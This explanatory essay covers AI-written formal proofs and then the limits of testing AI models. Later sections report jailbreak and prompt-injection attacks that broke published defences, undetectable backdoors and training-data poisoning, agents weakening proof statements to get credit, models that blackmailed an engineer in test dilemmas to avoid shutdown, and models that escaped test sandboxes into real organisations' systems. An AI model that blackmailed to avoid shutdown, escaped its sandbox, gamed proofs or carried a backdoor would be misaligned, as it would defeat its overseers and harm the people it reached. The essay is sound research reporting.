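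The effort needed to verify changes was less predictable. When the team added a system call that ran a short sequence of existing calls, writing it took a day and adjusting the proof took less than a week. Adding reply capabilities, single-use tokens that let a program answer whoever called it, changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and doing so during ordinary calls broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on.

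### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, began with existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. To use it, a library's developers write a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to one of the library's functions. The harness for an XML parser, for example, passes the bytes to the parser as if they were a document.

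Whoever writes a harness is in effect claiming that no string of bytes should crash the program. The fuzzer checks this claim for the strings it tries. Anthropic and Theorem converted the harnesses automatically into formal statements, and Anthropic's model Claude then had to prove them. For a compiled program *P*, consisting of a library and its harness, the statement is roughly

for every byte string *d* shorter than 64 MB, *P* run on *d* exits normally.

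According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means exiting without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code). The number of strings shorter than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could test only a negligible fraction of them. The 64 MB limit applies to the size of the data, not to the numbers written in it, so a message of a few dozen bytes can still give its length as 4,294,967,290. A theorem of this form would therefore rule out the length field fault.

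Claude proved such statements for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the study. That is 900 times the length of the 2009 seL4 proof. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

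Length is a poor measure of what a proof achieves, though. The seL4 team proved that its kernel does what a detailed specification describes. Claude's 239 theorems prove much less about each program, since a parser that ignored its input and returned nothing would satisfy them. Machine-written proofs may also be longer than necessary, because nobody has to read them.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared repairs. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a common XML parser. Some of the others were logic errors. As with the length field, the attempted proof fails at the bug, and where it fails indicates which input to try. Only the repaired version of a program can be proved never to crash, because the theorem is false while such a bug remains.

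Google had already been fuzzing these libraries, so the bugs are direct evidence that proof can expose faults that a long campaign of random testing misses. Other methods can find such faults too. Without proving anything, the AI systems that searched Firefox found hundreds of bugs that fuzzers had missed.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) calls for ways to prove that code is free of bugs, and says that formal verification no longer needs the years of expert effort that made it impractical for most projects. The study supports the claim about effort but falls short of proving code free of bugs, because a program can give wrong answers, or give the right answers to the wrong person, and still exit normally. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, more precisely describes the results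 as security properties of the compiled code.

### Trusting a proof that nobody reads

No one will read 180 million lines of Rocq, and no one needs to if the checker is sound. But flaws in the checker are more likely to be exploited when AI writes the proofs. People who write proofs by hand seldom look for mistakes in their proof assistant, whereas an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might stumble on one and use it. Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them. The worry is reasonable, since kirancodes.me reported a buffer overflow in the runtime that Lean itself uses. However, a checker is small compared with the proofs it checks, and examining it carefully once benefits every project that uses it.

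The model of the machine needs more attention. Claude's theorems concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a model of Linux. According to OpenNET, the model leaves out threads, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware, among other things. (A dynamically linked program loads shared libraries when it starts, instead of carrying its own copies.) The programs used musl, a small version of the standard C library, while most Linux systems use the larger glibc. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and link them dynamically against glibc.

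A laptop owner who installs the repaired libexpat therefore runs machine code that no theorem covers. The source code is the same, so the owner still benefits from the repairs. But the guarantee that no other input causes a crash covers only the RISC-V version, because a different compiler setting or C library could introduce a fault.

Closing this gap is hard but no longer looks remote. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete x86 program linked with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it to the moment it ends. The project began in mid-September 2026 and announced this result on 30 October. The function that compares two strings shows the difference in difficulty. In musl on RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, four of them jumps. The version that glibc chose for the project's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps,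 and glibc runs it before the program proper begins.

The x86 theorem has many conditions. The processor must be the particular model the team worked on, every request to Linux for memory must succeed, and nothing outside may interfere with the program. The program has a single thread and is statically linked. The theorem allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, though it limits what the program may do before that. Leip, who works for Zellic, a security company that hopes to use the method, discloses all of this.

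### Signal

A no-crash theorem has the same form for an image decoder as for an XML parser, but the second large result of the autumn concerned properties specific to one application. Signal is an encrypted messaging service whose protocol is meant to keep messages private even from the company that delivers them. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections, down to machine instructions.

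Proving this about machine code addresses the weakness of the WPA2 proof, whose model had no key installation step. A proof about a compiled program can't omit a step that the program performs, because the processor model has to account for every instruction, including those for steps that someone describing a protocol on paper would consider too minor to mention.

However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the agents worked on a small harness that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages, not on the Signal app or the whole of libsignal, the library the harness comes from. The theorem doesn't cover group conversations or anything the app does before it encrypts a message or after it decrypts one, so it doesn't rule out a thief reading messages off an unlocked phone.

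Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) claims only that the code meets the security properties the team specified. Ganglani's *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (2026) likewise distinguishes what DeepMind proved from the claim that Signal has "zero bugs". DeepMind has published the proofs and specifications, so outsiders can see which properties the team chose.

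Those readers should also check what the proof assumes about the ciphers. People who verify protocols usually assume perfect cryptography, in which an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. Under this assumption, trying to prove a protocol secure can still expose flaws like the one Lowe found in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, because his attack doesn't break the encryption. But the resulting proof doesn't rule out attacks on a weak cipher or on a phone that leaks its keys through timing.

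Signal itself is taking part in a separate public project called Signal Shot, with the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean (Lean FRO, 2026). It aims to verify the protocol and its implementation in the programming language Rust. Signal's programmers could relate a proof about the Rust code to the code they maintain, but users would have to trust the compiler or wait for a proof about its output.

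### What remains expensive

It is harder to establish how much human time AI saves than how many lines it writes, because teams rarely prove the same thing twice. Lean FRO reports on one proof about the part of the Move programming language that stops programs from misusing references to memory. The proof took 27 working days with AI help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That is roughly four or five times faster, which is much less dramatic than a proof 900 times as long as seL4's. The speedup also depends on the team's own guess, since it never did the proof without AI.

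One likely reason is that people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to say whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations happen in one indivisible step. If the answers are wrong, the proof won't apply to the queue in the program.

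Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, but they also have evidence for it. They start from a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had asked a Claude model to translate one of Anthropic's software kits into Lean and received 16 sets of repairs after a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. But Claude was reasoning about its own reading of the code, so if it had dropped an error path while translating, every proof would still have passed.

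Benchmarks suggest that this happens often. One team asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a data store that uses the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, old votes stayed on record after a server changed its vote, while the real program overwrites them. Across the leading AI models, the formal models scored near 100% for grammar but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

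A specification can also be wrong even when the model of the program is perfect. In one test, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false statement to translate into Lean: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system translated the statement but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, since the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is impossible, so the false claim became provable.

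The same thing can happen with software. A theorem that begins "if the configuration is valid" protects nobody if the definition of "valid" excludes every real configuration. Tolmach and Klaus point out that rewarding an agent for completing proofs gives it an incentive to weaken the statement when the code is wrong. They cite a system that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% preserved the original meaning. In another study, AI-written specifications for programs accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

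Engineers can reduce the mismatch between model and code. A translator that follows fixed rules makes the same mistake every time, so one correction repairs every translation, and its builders may be able to prove the rules correct, as Leroy did for CompCert. It takes less work to run the formal model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results. Working directly on machine code, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, avoids most of the problem. None of these methods helps if the specification states the wrong requirements.

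### A blockchain that left its model behind

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, has published a frank account of both problems. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, adding transactions in batches called blocks. Monad's computers save time by agreeing on the order of transactions before carrying them out. When they accept a transaction, they can check only the balance its sender had three blocks earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since. If the sender can't pay the fee when the transaction is carried out, the whole chain stops.

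To prevent this, Monad reserves 10 units of its currency, MON, in each account for fees. With some exceptions, the software cancels any transaction that would use any of the reserve for another purpose. In July 2025 the company's engineers spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq, by hand, that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. They think AI agents could now do more than 95% of that proof and cut the time to less than a week.

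The work was worthwhile before anyone had written the code, because the engineers found a mistake in the design document while trying to prove the property. The document had the software check only the sender's account. But Bob's transaction could trigger a program that emptied Alice's account, leaving her unable to pay for a transaction that the network had already accepted. In June 2026 the engineers gave the old document to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed this bug but found another, perhaps subtler one.

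The proof was about a model, and the code later diverged from it. Monad's computers run transactions in parallel by guessing each account's balance, then rerun any transaction that depended on a wrong guess. One group of programmers changed how the software records these dependencies. Another group, which was writing the reserve check at the same time, didn't learn of the change, so its code read a guessed balance without properly recording the dependency. On a test network, a transaction that couldn't pay its fee got through and crashed one computer. The others were unaffected because the fault appeared only with unlucky timing.

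The company repaired the fault long before the public launch and has since proved that the C++ function matches the model. Attempting that proof earlier would have exposed the fault. The theorem about the model was true throughout. This kind of failure is awkward for owners of verified software because a proof about a model stays valid even when the code no longer matches the model. The only protection is a proof about the code itself, rechecked after every change.

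AI may make such repeated proofs practical. When Category Labs wanted to let users choose the size of their reserve, OpenAI's coding agent Codex revised the formal model and proved the property again almost automatically. Changes like that used to take the seL4 team months, though Monad's model is far smaller than a kernel. Older and larger proofs are still not easy to change, as the seL4 team's work on time protection shows. Category Labs also finds that agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, then produce a counterexample at once when asked for one.

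The specification was useful even without a proof. Given the faulty C++ code and the design document, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the bug that had crashed the test computer. The engineers gave it the function's formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, but the sketch it produced was bogus. When they then asked for a case that violated the specification, it found the bug. Stating the broken rule helped in much the same way in Anthropic's experiment on logic bugs.

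Even a well-chosen property can leave out something users care about. A blockchain that accepted no transactions would satisfy the fee theorem. An internal review found that Monad was cancelling some transactions needlessly. The engineers realised afterwards that they should also have specified that the software should cancel a transaction only if letting it through could leave too little money to pay for a later one. The proof also assumes seven facts about how the rest of the system changes balances and permissions, and the company has not yet verified the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept.

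### Specifications from tests and existing code

If specifications are the scarce part, it would help to get them from material programmers have already produced. Anthropic and Theorem's use of fuzzing harnesses is the best evidence that this can work. Nobody had to write formal specifications for the 123 libraries by hand, because their developers had already shown, by writing the harnesses, which functions should withstand arbitrary input.

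Published standards are another source of specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. A specification can also describe an existing program. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude write an interpreter for a subset of Python and prove that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. They then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. The proof covers every program in the subset but depends on the description being right, which the random tests check only on a sample of programs.

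A specification taken from a test can't cover more than the test checks, and fuzzing harnesses mostly check that a program doesn't crash. Libcrux's faulty limit let the signature checker accept numbers it should have rejected, but it didn't cause a crash, so a no-crash theorem would have held. Such a theorem would also hold for a server that shows one customer another's records. The 239 theorems are valuable because the no-crash requirement covers a large and dangerous class of faults, but developers have written down far less about what each program is meant to do.

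Taking the specification from the code is riskier, because the code may be wrong. Someone who derived a specification from the original length field program would write that it reserves (*n* + 24) mod 2³² bytes, where "mod 2³²" means that the sum wraps around to zero at 2³². The program meets that specification for all 4.3 billion values of *n*, including the 24 that let an attacker overwrite memory, so a correct and complete proof would still leave the owner open to that attack.

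Specifications derived from code are better suited to showing that a program's behavior hasn't changed. A team that rewrites an old C library in Rust could prove that the new version behaves like the old one on every input. This would catch any mistakes introduced in the rewrite, but the new version would still have all the old ones. To catch those, the team needs a specification that wasn't derived from the code. Fonseca and colleagues' point that independent mistakes seldom match is less reassuring when one AI model reads a program, writes the specification from it and proves that the two agree.

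## Who attacks an AI system and what passing tests shows

The AI models that write these proofs come with nothing comparable themselves. No engineer can look at a model's billions of weights and read off what the model will do with a given prompt. Developers therefore judge their models mainly by testing. They send a model thousands of prompts and count the bad responses, which is the kind of evidence that security engineers have learned to distrust. The argument for extending that distrust to AI goes like this:

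1. Something searches for inputs on which the model fails.
2. The inputs that testers try don't represent that search.
3. One failure is enough to cause serious harm.
4. Passing tests is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point as the length field example with far larger numbers in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). If 10^100 of a program's 10^2,400 possible inputs make it misbehave, trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may still find one.

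Yudkowsky adds that the adversary matters less than the "optimization", by which he means any process that systematically selects for unusual outcomes. The argument therefore begins with "something" rather than "someone". How much of the argument holds depends on what is searching.

### Ordinary users

People who want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet aren't looking for failures, so a developer can test a model on a sample of real conversations and learn a good deal about how it will behave in the next million.

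In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a filter that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make weapons. They ran the filter for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Because the traffic came from ordinary customers, this is strong evidence of how often the filter would get in their way, but almost no evidence of how well it would stop someone trying to get past it.

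Even without an attacker, a model that gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations would do so about 50 times a day if people held 50 million conversations with it daily. If the developer can tolerate only one such failure in many billions of conversations, testing has the same limit as it does for airliners.

Ordinary users are also hard to separate from attackers. Someone who rewords a refused request until the model complies has begun searching for weaknesses as an attacker would, and can post the successful wording for others to use. A harmless user may ask a model to read an email or web page that someone else wrote with bad intentions.

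### People who craft inputs

A user jailbreaks a model by getting it to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else, perhaps to make it forward private data or delete files.

Developers have published many defences against both, often with near-perfect test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break 12 of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies how a defence responds and changes tactics. They ran three kinds of automated search and an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

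| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
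| Relies on a secret the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every trial; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The same benchmark's ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. These were honest tests, but the developers had designed several of the defences using known attacks and then tested them on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

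The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break, and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They acknowledge that a filter that stops casual misuse is still worth having. The percentages are not comparable with one another, because the team followed each defence's own test procedure. Still, the experiment is a very direct check on whether fixed test inputs represent an attacker's search, and for these 12 defences they did not.

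Anthropic trained classifiers, smaller models that inspect what goes into and comes out of the main one, and invited outsiders to beat them. According to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered a prize of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

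The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. It opened this version to the public for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get past the filter. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

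If 183 people fail, the calculation for hired teams puts the share of similar people who would succeed below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. In the public trial, 1 in 339 people (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with that estimate, although the two trials did not test identical systems. The estimate mattered little, however, because one person who succeeds can tell the others.

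The public trial was easier for attackers than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could watch for suspicious accounts and patch the weaknesses they found.

Later versions have done better. Cunningham and colleagues define a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest, over an estimated 1,736 hours. No attack on the newest version was universal. The improvement is probably real, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and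 the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%.

According to a footnote in their paper, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers from outside the programme then found several in the same system, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so the result depended on who did the testing.

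The experts' work has since become easier to automate. People still did better than programs in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 experiments, where the search program succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios and the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's classifiers.

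The institute's testers have found a way past every leading system they have examined. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by one of the testers, reports that the time this took rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Hours of expert work are a useful obstacle to a casual attacker, but not to a government. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, from the security company Penligent, cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, which says the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks it was told about.

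A single successful prompt injection is often enough for serious harm, since a model needs to send a confidential file only once. A single answer about weapons may be of little use, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. The US government seems to have set a lower threshold. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over what the company called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026). The models returned in July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique, and MetaSecAlign's developers could have quoted a similar one, 98%.

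### Someone who tampered with training

An attacker who has influenced how a model was made can plant a failure instead of searching for one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few insignificant digits in their application so that the model always approves it. The bank tests the model on old applications and finds that it is accurate, but this test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

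The bank cannot detect the tampering if it can only send the model inputs and look at its outputs. The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The tampered model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the company's chosen answer, and otherwise it answers as the original model would. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ.

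To state the result precisely, let *h* be the honest model, *h*′ the tampered one and *n* the length of the key. Let *D* be any test that runs in a practical amount of time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of *n*. Then

|P(*D* accepts *h*) − P(*D* accepts *h*′)| is negligible,

which means that as *n* grows, the difference eventually becomes smaller than 1/*n*^*k* for every fixed *k*. The testers may choose their questions as cleverly as they like and base each one on the previous answers. Karger and Schell's trap door in Multics, with its 72-bit key, was safe from anyone who tried keys one by one. This theorem covers every efficient strategy.

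The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but without them digital signatures and most of modern cryptography would be impossible.

A bank that could inspect the model's weights might find the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the part that checks signatures. Their second theorem covers testers who can see the weights, and it applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then detect the backdoor, even given all the weights and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions,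 are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same family of problems for codes meant to withstand quantum computers.

Today's large models aren't this simple. Developers start them from random numbers but then adjust every layer, and it is an open question whether a backdoor of the second type could survive those adjustments. The signature backdoor can survive further training. The theorems show that such backdoors are possible, but they don't show that anyone has planted one.

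Passing tests gives the bank even less assurance here than it would against an outsider. Suppose the bank thinks there is an even chance that the company cheated. Its tests would almost never detect the backdoor, so the chance stays at about one half no matter how many tests pass.

The bank would learn more by checking how the company trained the model. In principle, the company could prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers the bank had supplied. Producing this proof takes far more computing than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help a bank that is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the procedure. The bank could also add random noise to each input and average the answers, which disrupts a backdoor that depends on tiny changes to the input. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes are.

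Someone can tamper with a model without being its trainer, because models learn from text that anyone can put on the internet. Joint work by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025 suggests that planting harmful examples in training data may be easier than people had believed. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made this way would probably leave traces that someone with the weights could find, so inspection is more promising in this case.

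### A model that behaves differently when tested

The last case involves no outside attacker. A model may behave well in tests and badly in use, either because the tests resemble its training but real situations don't, or because it detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

Good evidence supports the more innocent explanation. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did seriously unethical things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this. The researchers experimented on models whose initial training predated the publication of the dilemmas, so that the models couldn't have read about them.

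Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptation in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

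A model trained on a different set of examples did as well on the test with one twenty-eighth as much training text, and it did better on a broader assessment. These examples look much less like the test because a human user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. The contrast also appears in Anthropic's products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitation dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

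Small details of a test can also affect the result. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Good behaviour in one set of examples also doesn't establish what a model has learned from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models read different documents about their intended values and then received identical alignment training, but they generalised to different values.

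None of these models needed to deceive anyone to pass, because the developers themselves adjusted each model until it passed. Teachers have the same problem with students who have seen last year's exam. A developer therefore learns most from a test when nobody has trained the model on anything like it.

A model that deliberately behaved well only when observed would be a far worse problem, because it would in effect have a backdoor triggered by the absence of a tester. Kutasov and colleagues' results are not evidence of that. Models have, however, become able to search for vulnerabilities themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own records, and *Investigating three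 real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and got into a real organisation's systems. The incidents show that people who design a test can misjudge what a model will find in it. They don't show that the models meant to mislead their testers, since these were tests of hacking ability and the models had been assigned to attack.

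### The dispute over the security analogy

Yudkowsky wants AI developers to adopt what Bruce Schneier called the security mindset. His example is a file of passwords. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" tries to outwit an imagined thief by encrypting the file and hiding the key. A programmer with the security mindset doesn't want to assume that nobody will find the key, and removes that assumption by storing only the output of a one-way function, from which a thief can't recover the passwords.

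For AI, this means developers shouldn't rely on guesses about how fast a system might improve, or on an operator noticing trouble in time. The system should wait for permission before it uses any new ability. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky argues that the mindset matters most for a new kind of system, for which no best practices exist yet.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the analogy is a bad one, because neural networks keep working after changes that would break a security system. One can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance, or add together the weight changes from two separate rounds of training and get a model that is good at both tasks. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually breaks it or creates a vulnerability.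 Intuitions from one field may therefore be useless in the other.

Pope's main objection is that nobody is attacking. If a security measure stops 99% of new attacks, attackers switch to the remaining 1%, and the measure soon stops almost none. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, the way machine learning works doesn't change in response. "There's no creative intelligence that's plotting your demise," Pope writes. Pope accepts that clever users attack deployed models, but the models don't help them. ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone behave badly too, and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Pope judges an AI by whether it tries to avoid the inputs that would corrupt it.

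Pope also notes that a break in computer security is usually indisputable, whereas alignment researchers tend to disagree about what a result means. The disagreement over whether the Fable jailbreak was serious supports this, even though it concerned an attack by users, the case the security analogy fits best.

Yudkowsky and Pope hardly differ on outside attackers, and the evidence from Nasr and colleagues and from Anthropic's trials supports them both. They disagree about training, where Kutasov and colleagues' experiments partly support each of them. Yudkowsky was right that a search can spoil the evidence without any adversary, because adjusting a model to pass a test made the test result unreliable. Pope can reply that the remedy was ordinary experimental work, which found cheap training data with effects well beyond the test, and that nobody needed an airtight defence to make progress.

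Pope's 99% still leaves the developer to recognise the other 1%. Pope suggests training several models and having them check one another, which should work if they fail in different ways and none of them hides its failures. But Pope also concedes that a sufficiently bad failure would itself create an adversary, the misaligned AI. If that AI could tell when it was being tested, the developer would see the same good results from it as from the other 99.

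## What has been proved about neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation with known numbers in it, so people can prove theorems about its outputs without understanding why it produces them. Most of the theorems so far concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network get them wrong. A robustness certificate rules these out around one particular input by guaranteeing that no change smaller than a given radius will alter the network's answer.

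### A certificate from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get such a certificate for any image classifier, whatever its size or design. To label an image, the owner makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows the normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No attacker can then change the majority answer with an alteration smaller than

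R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to 0.64 could change one value by 163 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a hundred values by 16 each, or a thousand by 5 each. A photograph of the size these classifiers usually take has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by only 0.4 of a step.

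The proof works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. Even the worst possible classifier, which would make all its mistakes on the side the attacker moves towards, would still give the original label to 75% of the noisy copies after an alteration of size 0.3. That share would not fall to half until the alteration reached 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

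The owner has to estimate p_A and p_B by sampling. The 3/*n* rule is of little use against attackers who choose their inputs, but it is valid here because the owner chooses the noise. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the owner can be 95% confident that p_A is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of about 1.37. The theorem turns this statistical result about random inputs into a guarantee for every input within that radius. But doubling the radius this way would take more than 150 million copies, all with the same label.

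The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so the label may still be wrong. It applies only to that one image and to the majority vote, not to the original classifier running alone. An attacker who rotates the image slightly may change thousands of colour values by more than the radius allows.

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The classifier for radius 0.5 labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly, but the one for radius 3, which needed more noise, labeled only 44% correctly.

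### Certificates without sampling

One can avoid sampling by limiting how sensitive the network is. Suppose that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than *K* times that distance. Then, if the winning label leads by a wide enough margin, no small alteration can change it. However, the limits for successive layers multiply, so a limit of 2 per layer becomes more than 1,000 after ten layers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) kept the limit at 1 by building the network from operations that never increase distances.

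The largest of these networks has about two billion parameters (learned numbers), while most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of the same type. Randomised smoothing achieved higher accuracy in 2019, but these certificates have no sampling error and don't need thousands of noisy copies of each image.

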